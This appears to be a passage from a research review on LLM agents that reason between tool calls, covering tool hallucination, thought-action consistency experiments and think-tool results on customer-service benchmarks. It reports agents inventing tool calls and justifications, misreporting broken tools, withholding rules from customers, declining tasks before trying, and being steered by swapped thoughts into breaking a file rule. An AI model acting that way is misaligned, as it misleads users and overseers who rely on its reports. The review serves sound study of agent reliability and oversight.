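| After training with thoughts | 90.2 | 100.0 |

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that always calls a tool loses no points for it if every task has a suitable one. The version with thoughts improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate tool-use benchmark, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

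Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning. They also found that tool hallucination rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools. But the version with thoughts had learned its training tasks much better than the one without. If those tasks always rewarded calling a tool, the version with thoughts would have learned more strongly to call one every time. A fairer test would compare the two at the same level of reward, for example by using an early copy of the version with thoughts, from when its reward had reached only 0.28.

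The wording of the tests may have contributed too. In the test where no tools were available, requests named the missing tool and asked the model to use it. In the other test, the prompt for reasoning models told them to think and then call functions. A model that followed these instructions too literally would have failed.

The effect was smaller in Qwen3 models, which let users turn thinking on or off. With no tool available, turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, about four more requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. Qwen3-32B's rate rose by about four percentage points in each test. Thinking can make the problem worse, but these models' low rates with no tool show that a reasoning model can hallucinate tools far less often than nine times in ten.

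Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have reduced the rate with no tool available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced it to 55.8%, but also reduced the average reward on tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. In these pairs, the good response stated that a tool was missing, or called the right tool when there was one.

Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off between honesty and usefulness as unavoidable, but they tested only two remedies on one small model. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for reporting that it could not complete a task, and it misrepresented a broken browsing tool far less often than o3 did. The two tests are different, but OpenAI's result suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour by including impossible tasks in training.

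### What a fair comparison would require

Testing whether training makes thoughts useful requires two copies of the same model that learn from the same tasks and rewards, one with thoughts between its tool calls and one without. The copies should also use equal amounts of compute. Yin and colleagues trained both copies on the same tasks and rewards, but they don't report compute, and the copy with thoughts may have used more because writing them takes extra tokens.

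Suppose the model generates 4,000 tokens per attempt with thoughts and 1,000 without. For the same number of generated tokens, the version without thoughts could make four times as many training attempts. When answering questions, it could use the saved tokens for more searches or for several attempts followed by a vote. Thoughts would be worth generating only if they improved results more than these alternatives.

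A third copy could learn to write one long thought before its first tool call and none afterwards. Comparing it with the interleaved copy would separate the value of reasoning between calls from the value of reasoning in general, which a comparison with a copy that writes no thoughts cannot do. A fourth copy could learn to think at every step with its earlier thoughts deleted. Comparing this copy with the interleaved one would measure the value of keeping earlier thoughts, without removing anything a model had learned to rely on.

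The tasks should require many calls that depend on earlier results, since an agent that searches once has little to plan. Some tasks should have no suitable tool. Researchers would also need to report pass^k alongside average success and repeat the training several times, because a single collapsed run could otherwise decide the result.

The comparisons by Xu, He and Yin and their colleagues all used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Only the developers of those commercial models could run the full experiment on them, because outsiders can't retrain them.

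## Whether an agent's actions follow its written thoughts

A thought can improve a plan only if it affects what the agent does next, and it can explain an action only if it helped cause that action. An agent can fail by ignoring a correct thought, such as when it writes that a drawer is empty and then searches it again. It can also fail by following a mistaken thought, such as when it writes that a full drawer is empty and never opens it. Making agents follow their thoughts more closely would prevent only the first kind of failure.

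### Invalid actions after a thought

Bhambri and colleagues found that in their ALFWorld runs, the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude Haiku. They conclude that the models could not act on their own thoughts.

Invalid actions are an imperfect measure of whether an agent follows its written thoughts. An agent that writes "next I need to take the apple" and then words the command wrongly has followed its thought but still made an invalid move. The same is true of an agent that tries to take the apple because it mistakenly thinks there is one. An agent can also ignore its thought and make a valid move, such as going to the shelf after deciding to check the fridge. Bhambri and colleagues found that a typical thought listed every possible location to visit, so many different actions were often consistent with it.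 The figures for invalid actions also need to be compared with those for act-only agents, which make invalid moves too.

### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured more directly whether a model acts on what it has worked out. Their agent is in a room with several buttons, and each button gives a random reward around its own average. The agent has 50 presses and must balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

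A well-known algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by scoring each button. In its standard form, the score is

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term favours buttons that the agent has rarely pressed. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

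The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games, 87% of its calculations put the right button on top. Yet when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, which was the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

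The gap arose mainly because the agent tended not to try new buttons. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, the same model came close to UCB's performance. This suggests that it could use the rewards sensibly once it had seen a reward from each button.

Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. After 30,000 updates, the share of available buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50% to 70%. The written reasoning mattered, because a version trained without it barely matched the untrained model that used it. However, the researchers measured the knowing-doing gap in the 27B model and trained only the 2B and 9B models. Their results are good evidence that training increased exploration,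 but weaker evidence that it made actions follow the calculations more closely.

A similar gap exists in newer models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores how consistently models act on their awareness of what they can do without help. On tasks that needed no external tool, models with higher scores tended to make fewer tool calls (correlation of −0.75). Consistent models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini averaged less than one needless call per task, while a less consistent Claude 4.5 model averaged more than two. Models were also less consistent on tasks that required more complex logic.

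### Reasoning, conclusion and action in poker

An agent can reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or take an action that doesn't match its conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these two failures using agents that played Texas Hold'em poker. Some agents had to end their reasoning with a labelled decision, such as "call" or "raise", before submitting the move.

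The move contradicted the labelled decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to guess the decision from the free text, the apparent rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong phrase when the text discussed several moves. Some reports of agents ignoring their own reasoning could therefore be measurement errors. But the label came immediately before the move, so the agent only had to repeat a word, and the low rates don't show that agents would follow a plan they wrote twenty steps earlier.

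Errors were more common in the step from reasoning to conclusion. In another test, agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the "pot odds" (the chance of winning at which calling a bet breaks even), and a rule for choosing a move. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five percentage points. Haiku called instead, explaining that its hand was only marginal.

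Of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, 38% came from bad estimates, 33% from misapplying the rule and 29% from borderline cases. Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and 99.5% of these mistakes were too cautious, whereas an inability to compare two numbers would have produced errors in both directions. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate of misapplication, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplying the rule caused only 8% of errors.

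The rule was a crude guide to poker. A good player wouldn't raise in every such hand, so some of Haiku's caution may have been better judgement than following the rule. Its moves were still inconsistent with its written reasoning, and a person who read the numbers and the rule would have predicted the wrong move. Gemma2's actions may have departed from its reasoning at the same step, since Schmied and colleagues checked its calculated scores but did not separate them from the conclusion it drew.

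### Mistaken thoughts that the agent follows

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, give examples of thoughts that led an agent astray. In their system, one copy of Qwen3-8B planned the work and sent tasks to helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. They compared runs in which the planner did or did not write out its thinking, and describe three ways in which thinking made things worse:

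- **Skipping a needed tool.** The planner worked through a computation in its thoughts and confidently gave a wrong answer. Without thinking, it ran code and got the right one.
- **Biasing a search.** The planner already had a strong belief about part of the question, and wrote a query to confirm it. Without thinking, it searched for the answer directly and found it in one call.
- **Giving up before searching.** The planner decided that it could not access an online document, and returned a disclaimer without having tried.

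In each case, the agent acted consistently with its thoughts, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong. These thoughts all replaced an observation that the agent could easily have obtained. This differs from the overthinking that Cuadron and colleagues studied, because the harm came from the thought's content, and even a short thought could have caused it.

Despite these examples, thinking raised the system's overall score from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA and from 20% to 55% on AIME problems. The AIME score rose even though the planner with thinking stopped using tools altogether, so skipping a tool was often the right choice. In another example, the planner without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it detected that the tool didn't exist and found the answer with one web search.

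Żywot and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the failures and did not report how common each was. The comparison also can't show that a particular thought caused a particular mistake, because turning thinking on changes everything the planner writes.

### How to test whether a thought causes an action

In a better test, researchers replace one of the agent's thoughts with a different one, keep everything before it in the context the same, and compare the probabilities of the agent's next actions. If the probabilities don't change, the difference between the two thoughts had no effect on that decision.

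The choice of τ′ determines what the test can show. Deleting the thought tests whether the agent needs one. Replacing it with filler of the same length tests whether any text of that length would work as well. Replacing it with a thought that supports a different action tests whether the agent acts on the thought's content.

Researchers can also let the agent continue after the change, writing new thoughts and taking new actions. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalizes this test, in which researchers replace one step with a contradictory one and rerun the agent from that point. If the final answer stays the same, the thought may have had no influence, or the agent may have noticed the error and recovered. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by looking at the very next action.

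### Swapping thoughts in a file-system task

Mouseli and Moayedi's *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) ran tests of this kind on Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. From time to time, a background process switched a file's lock and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history by starting with the file's first listed state and counting the switches.

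The experiment used 400 saved decision points for each model, with different text supplied before the next command. The table shows how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No thought | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Filler of the same length | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
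| Thought from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of every file's state | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own thought | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Filler had no effect, so extra text alone was not enough. With the correct table, the agent still often moved files that the table listed as locked, which is more surprising because the table gave it every fact it needed. The agent's own thoughts must have contributed something besides the facts, probably the step from "this file is locked" to "so I should leave it alone".

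Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had the model write a thought for each history, swapped the thoughts, and counted how often the agent moved the file.

| The file was | Thought written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | No thought | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | An unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
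| Locked | No thought | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | A locked file | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | An unlocked file | 43 | 41 |

When given a thought written for an unlocked file, the agent moved the file about as often when it was locked as when it was unlocked. It followed the thought even though its context still contained the correct information. When the agent wrote its own thoughts, it never moved the locked file, and it moved the unlocked file more often than it did without thoughts. The thoughts' influence on its actions therefore improved or reduced reliability depending on whether the thoughts were correct.

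The result partly depended on the model. In a harder version, the file's lock had switched once since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped thoughts, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. Qwen3.5-9B seldom moved the file whichever thought it received, so swapping had little effect.

A thought can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later. The researchers found 75 points for each model where an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without a new thought, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times if the old note was still in its context and 10 times if it was not. Writing a new thought reduced the 31 moves to only 21. In a rerun with new thoughts, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

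This helps to explain why deleting old thoughts made little difference in the eight-turn episodes. Writing a new thought before each action lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping its earlier thoughts lowered it by only another 0.5. Keeping them helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where it reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. MiniMax reported larger losses from deleting old thoughts, but it tested a model trained with those thoughts in its context, whereas Qwen3's standard format removes them.

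### Decisions that form before or during the reasoning

A thought's influence also depends on how settled the decision is. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid with a locked door. The researchers repeatedly interrupted its reasoning and forced it to choose a direction. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 35%, slightly above chance with four options. By the final quarter, this had risen to 92%. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

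They also inserted a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the model's choice when it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The model had to act immediately, with no chance to reason about the inserted sentence and reject it, so these rates may overstate the effect on an agent that can keep reasoning.

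Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence that the decision to call a tool can form before the written reasoning begins. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, using only the models' internal activations just before they began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 for both models on the two benchmarks tested.

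To see whether these activations affected the decision, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between cases that ended in a tool call and cases that did not. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model was running. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the difference. A difference taken from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

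The written reasoning often adapted to the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Normally, it explained that it could not play music. When the researchers pushed it towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set to 100, and set it. Two other language models compared such responses with the normal ones. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that it had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

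This is a serious problem for anyone reading thoughts as explanations, but it doesn't show that the thoughts had no effect. The push stayed on while the model wrote both its reasoning and its decision, so it may have influenced the decision partly through the reasoning. The strongest push reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model was thinking than when it was not (62% against 29% in one test). It is also unsurprising that a decision can be predicted early when the request and the list of tools nearly determine it. Much more was left to work out in the thoughts when the task took several steps of reasoning, such as navigating a grid or working out which files were locked.

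### What this means for inspecting and correcting agents

Yao and colleagues claimed that ReAct lets people see why an agent acts and correct it by editing its thoughts. They illustrated this with a single ALFWorld game, which the agent completed only after a person edited two of its thoughts. They pointed out that this was much less work than typing dozens of commands. Changing a few actions of an act-only agent might not have affected the rest of its behaviour. They left a systematic study to future work.

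The later experiments support the claim that editing thoughts can control an agent, although the type of edit matters. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about locks in a finished thought, the agent's move changed in only one pair. The thought still contained its old conclusion, which the agent apparently followed. Replacing the whole thought worked, and in the grid experiment, so did inserting a sentence that named an action. A person correcting an agent should therefore change the conclusion as well as the fact, or let the agent reason again after the correction. The ALFWorld agent could write further thoughts after each edit, which may be one reason the demonstration succeeded.

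An edit can also fail because the agent can reach its original answer another way. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that models respond to changes in an intermediate result, but the response depends on the direction of the change and on whether the original input offers another route. It also describes a test where the model must pass the intermediate result to a tool. If someone edits the result and the tool call still contains the old value, the model has ignored the edit. Developers could use a similar check on real agents, since tool calls are easy to record.

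The claim about inspection is weaker. A person can read a thought and see a mistaken assumption, as with the agent that decided a document was inaccessible without trying to open it. But the agent may have written a plausible thought to fit a decision it was already likely to make, and reading the thought won't reveal this. Thoughts are more informative when the agent needs them to work out the right action, as in the file-system task. Even there, the swapped thoughts show that an attacker who could alter an agent's reasoning could make it break a rule it would otherwise follow.

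Users cannot correct the leading commercial models by editing their thoughts, because Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the raw reasoning. Users can still interrupt the agent with a new instruction, but they could do that with an act-only agent too. The experiments that swapped thoughts or inserted sentences used open models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer, so nobody outside the companies that run the largest models knows how strongly those models follow an edited thought.

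## Why a pause to think helps some customer-service agents and harms others

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a think tool greatly improved an agent's handling of airline customers. In 2026, researchers who gave almost the same tool to other models found that it usually made them perform worse. Anthropic's agent could choose when to think, while the later agents had to think before every step. That difference is the obvious explanation for the conflicting results, but neither study tested it directly.

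### The test that both studies used

In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following private instructions, and the agent can learn what the customer wants only through conversation. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

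In one airline task, a customer asks to change a flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The policy forbids changes to such tickets but allows customers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The agent explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and the customer decides just to cancel. The correct action depends partly on what the agent told the customer.

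In their original 2024 tests, Yao, Shinn and colleagues found that function calling worked better than either ReAct or act-only prompting with the best models of the time. ReAct beat act-only prompting. Giving function-calling agents a think tool didn't help, and they suspected this was because the models had not been trained to reason that way.

### An optional think tool

Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the think tool that comes with τ-bench. On airline tasks, adding the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests raised the success rate on a single attempt from 0.370 to 0.570. The tool helped less without this prompt. On retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812. The improvements persisted up to pass^5, which measures how often the agent succeeds in all five attempts at the same task.

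The airline result is large, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Anthropic tested the agent with neither the tool nor the prompt, with the tool alone, and with both, but not with the prompt alone. The prompt's examples of how to apply a complicated policy might have helped even without the tool. The retail comparison doesn't have this problem, but with five attempts at each task, its gain of 2.9 points would be only a little over one standard error.

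Think tools have also helped outside customer service. Anthropic found an average gain of 1.6% on SWE-bench, the set of software bugs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the think tool from a system for solving visual puzzles lowered pass@2 from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut costs by 32%. That experiment could not show whether the tool helped because it gave the model a private place to write or because the model wrote more.

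Docker's *Think Tool* documentation describes the tool as most useful for models without built-in reasoning, which matches Anthropic's later preference for extended thinking. In the 2025 airline test, extended thinking did about as well as the tool alone and clearly worse than the tool with the special prompt.

Other tests of built-in reasoning on the airline tasks were less favourable. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 56% without extra reasoning to 44% at the high reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 54% to 32%. Claude Opus 4 scored 44% in both conditions. Each agent attempted each of the 50 tasks once, so the standard error of a difference is about ten points, and only the Opus 4.1 result is hard to attribute to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56% without extra reasoning also compares with 37% in Anthropic's software, a gap about as large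 as the gain from the think tool and its prompt.

Whether the software keeps old thoughts may also matter. A thought written with the tool normally stays in the context like any other tool call, but built-in reasoning may not. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that the official code for τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, deletes all earlier reasoning, which lowered scores by 3 to 5 points compared with keeping the reasoning since the customer's last message.

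### A compulsory thought before every step

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, required agents to call the think tool before every reply to the customer and every other tool call. According to its description, the tool was for complex reasoning or keeping notes, but the prompt overrode this and gave thinking "the HIGHEST priority". A revised version of the paper, *Thinking Is Not Telling*, covers five models in three scenarios: retail, airline, and a phone assistant that handles tasks such as setting reminders.

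The table gives pass^2, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | Retail, no thoughts | Retail, compulsory thoughts | Airline, no thoughts | Airline, compulsory thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.7 | 46.1 | 34.7 | 35.3 |

GPT-5 also did worse with compulsory thoughts in both retail and airline. The retail losses are consistent across models, but the airline results vary. Airline has fewer than half as many tasks, so its scores are noisier. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1's single-attempt airline score fell from 58% to 52%, whereas its pass^2 score above rose.

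Across both domains, requiring thoughts lowered the single-attempt success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 5.5 percentage points each. Each drop is a little under two standard errors, given three attempts at each of 165 tasks. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the requirement harms performance.

The first version also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37 points in retail and 38 in airline. Such a large loss suggests a more basic problem than a change in how the model talked to customers. For example, if the software limited the number of steps, compulsory thoughts could have used up half of them, but the paper doesn't give a step limit.

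### What the customer isn't told

Li and colleagues argue that thinking makes agents more "introverted", meaning that they reason privately and then tell the customer less. In their main example, a retail customer wants to return several items, including a garden hose, and cancel a second hose they have just ordered. The customer's instructions include a preference to leave the order unchanged if the agent can't cancel just that hose.

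The order includes other items, and the agent can cancel only the whole order, so the correct outcome is to process the returns and cancel nothing. The agent with compulsory thoughts asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without saying that it would apply to the whole order, so the customer had no reason to withdraw the request. The agent without thoughts succeeded on the same task.

To find out whether this was typical, Li and colleagues divided agents' replies into statements and counted those that gave the customer information. Nearly all the models disclosed less when they were required to think. Several also wrote fewer long replies (at least 150 tokens). DeepSeek-V3.1's average fell from 1.24 to 0.40 per conversation, and GPT-4o's from 0.64 to 0.12.

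GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are exceptions. GPT-5 averaged about three long replies per conversation with or without compulsory thoughts, and Gemini's average fell only from 0.42 to 0.34, which could be chance. Both models still did worse when thoughts were compulsory, so shorter replies can't be the whole explanation. The theory may apply to these models in another form, because a long reply can also omit the one rule that matters.

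### Adding the missing information

Counting statements can't show that missing information caused the failures. The revised paper tests this by changing what the agent told the customer and continuing the conversation:

1. The researchers paired each failed attempt with compulsory thoughts with a successful attempt at the same task without thoughts. This gave 214 pairs from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.
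2. GPT-4.1 marked where each agent had corrected a mistaken belief, listed options, stated a rule, described a consequence or volunteered data from the company's records. It had to quote the exact words each time.
3. In the failed attempt, the researchers found the last point where the customer had a decision to make before the agent first changed the database.
4. A language model rewrote the agent's reply at that point to include information from the successful attempt that was missing from the failed one.
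5. The agent and the simulated customer continued from the new reply.

Li and colleagues compared this with two controls. One made the reply longer and more polite without adding information. The other added the agent's own private thoughts from the failed attempt. They also reran the agent, requiring it to think, until it succeeded, and added its thoughts from the successful attempt. The table combines both models and both domains.

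| Added to the reply | First database change corrected (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words only | 6.1 | 19.0 |
| Thoughts from the failed attempt | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Missing information from a success without thoughts | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts from a success with thoughts | 16.4 | 25.5 |

The first column covers only cases where the agent's first change to the database was wrong. Supplying the missing information corrected about 56 of 477 such changes, while lengthening the reply without that information corrected 29. This is reasonable evidence that missing information contributed to some wrong actions. The failed agents had most often left out a correction or a rule.

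The effect on whole tasks is much weaker. Adding the missing information led to success in 20.2% of cases, compared with 19.0% for extra words. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in retail, adding the information did worse than adding extra words (11.6% against 25.9%). Li and colleagues explain that an agent can still make other mistakes after its first change.

The researchers did not continue the failed conversations with the original reply left unchanged, which would have been a useful further control. Since the agent and the customer both behave somewhat randomly, some conversations would probably have succeeded on a second try. The 19.0% for extra words may therefore measure the benefit of trying again.

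The experiment also can't separate the inserted text's effect on the customer from its effect on the agent. The text becomes part of the agent's context, so a sentence about the cancellation rule reminds the agent of the rule as well as informing the customer. The agent might then act correctly even if the customer ignored the sentence.

Revealing thoughts from failed attempts worked no better than padding. This complicates the claim that agents think of the right thing but don't say it, because revealing those thoughts should then have helped. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange some boots from the same order, but the shop can't process both a return and an exchange for one order. In its private thought, the agent noted that the items shared an order and that the new boots were in stock, then planned to prepare both requests. It didn't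 mention the rule there, so its mistake came before it wrote its reply.

### Asking the agent to disclose more

Li and colleagues also tried adding to the agent's prompt an instruction to interact actively and disclose as much information as possible. The table shows the percentage success rate on a single attempt across retail and airline tasks.

| Model | No thoughts | No thoughts, disclosure prompt | Compulsory thoughts | Compulsory thoughts, disclosure prompt |
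|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 60.6 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 62.6 |

The instruction helped the agents with compulsory thoughts more than the others, as the theory predicts. But even when all the agents had the instruction, those without thoughts did better, by 3.0 points with GPT-4o and 2.2 points with DeepSeek-V3.1.

The exception was GPT-4o on airline tasks. With compulsory thoughts, adding the disclosure prompt raised its success rate from 35.3% to 48.0% and its pass^2 from 19.3% to 33.3%. The 48.0% success rate was slightly above the 45.3% it achieved with the prompt alone. Anthropic similarly found that thinking helped most on airline tasks when the agent also had suitable instructions, although its prompt asked for different things.

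Changing the think tool's description was a less reliable fix. GPT-4o did better when the description focused on what the customer needed to know, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did better when it focused on the database, the agent's tools and its next action. Compulsory thoughts still lowered GPT-4o's success rate, from 56.2% to 51.3%, when a stronger model, GPT-5, played the customer.

### Faults in the airline tasks

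Some airline tasks are poor tests of either study's claims. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks, compared with 6% of retail tasks. The correct response to an airline task is often to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37% on the airline tasks without thinking, which is no better than the agent that does nothing.

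If thinking makes an agent more willing to refuse, its airline score can rise even if it gets no better at carrying out valid requests. Anthropic's overall scores don't show which kind of task improved, but a breakdown by whether the correct response changed the database would help show this.

The answer key is also unreliable. Princeton's *Benchmark* pages, which compare agents' reliability, list known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton now maintains a set of the other 26. In some of the excluded tasks, the answer marked correct broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight the agent should have refused to cancel. If thinking made an agent follow the policy more carefully, it would have lost points on those tasks.

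A later revision, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that some ambiguities in the policy remain. Two revised tasks depend on the same clause, but the answer key treats a workaround as allowed in one and forbidden in the other. These faults make differences on the original airline tasks hard to interpret, though they don't explain the losses in retail.

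### Which differences could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter. Both used the same airline and retail policies, and the difficulty of each policy could help explain why results vary between airline and retail.

| Possible factor | Anthropic | Li and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Optional | Before every step | No |
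| Instructions | Examples of reasoning for airline, none for retail | Default description, then several alternatives | Partly |
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and others | Partly |
| Policy difficulty | Airline harder than retail | Same two policies | No |

The most plausible explanation for the conflicting retail results is that some models were required to think and others could choose. Claude improved slightly with the optional tool and no special instructions, while the models that had to use it did worse. An agent doesn't need a new thought before asking for an order number, and an unnecessary thought can distract it or shorten its reply. But optional and required thinking were tested on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement.

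Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a more selective approach on τ²-bench. Their software detects requests that involve conflicting instructions or several linked changes, and makes the agent check each change before altering the database. In retail, this improved results on requests with such conflicts in all three set-ups, but results across all tasks were mixed. The system also encourages the agent to clarify conflicts with the customer, so the gains may come from better communication as well as better timing of the agent's thinking.

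The disclosure prompt helped both models that had to think, so instructions clearly matter. It is less clear whether they explain Anthropic's large airline gain without a test of its prompt alone. The most useful experiment would keep the model and instructions the same and compare no think tool, an optional one and a compulsory one.

Differences between models don't neatly separate the two studies, since even within *Thinking Is Not Telling*, GPT-4.1 gained on airline tasks while GPT-4o lost. Thinking may also cause harm in different ways. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping with budgets and coupons, built-in thinking helped most agents overall, but Qwen3.6-27B lost more tasks than it gained. Its calculator use fell from 4.21 calls per task to 1.19, and it made more calculation errors, which telling it to disclose more to the customer would not have corrected.

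Policy difficulty could explain only some of the results. Anthropic attributes the benefit of its airline prompt to the complexity of the airline's policy. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also did relatively better with thoughts in the airline domain than in retail, but GPT-4o did relatively worse. The two domains also differ in their tools and customers, and airline has many more tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. To measure the effect of policy difficulty, researchers would have to change only the rules and keep the tools and customers the same.

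## Whether mistakes accumulate or get corrected over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Over a long task, an agent's ability to recover from mistakes can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

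Interleaving could help or hinder recovery from mistakes. An observation can expose a mistake, as when a test fails after a bad edit, and the model can then use a thought to work out which step caused it. But the mistake also stays in the context, where the model may imitate it, and a long record of failed attempts can make the model lose track of the goal.

### The compounding calculation

Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. The chance of completing the task is

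[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. (The formula ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If an agent has step accuracy p and never repairs a mistake, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

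H = ln s / ln p

steps. At even odds, an agent with 90% accuracy can manage about 7 steps, one with 99% accuracy 69, and one with 99.9% accuracy 693. The last improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps, yet it makes tasks ten times as long possible. Demanding more reliability has the opposite effect. With 99% accuracy, the limit falls from 69 steps at even odds to 22 at 80% and just one at 99%.

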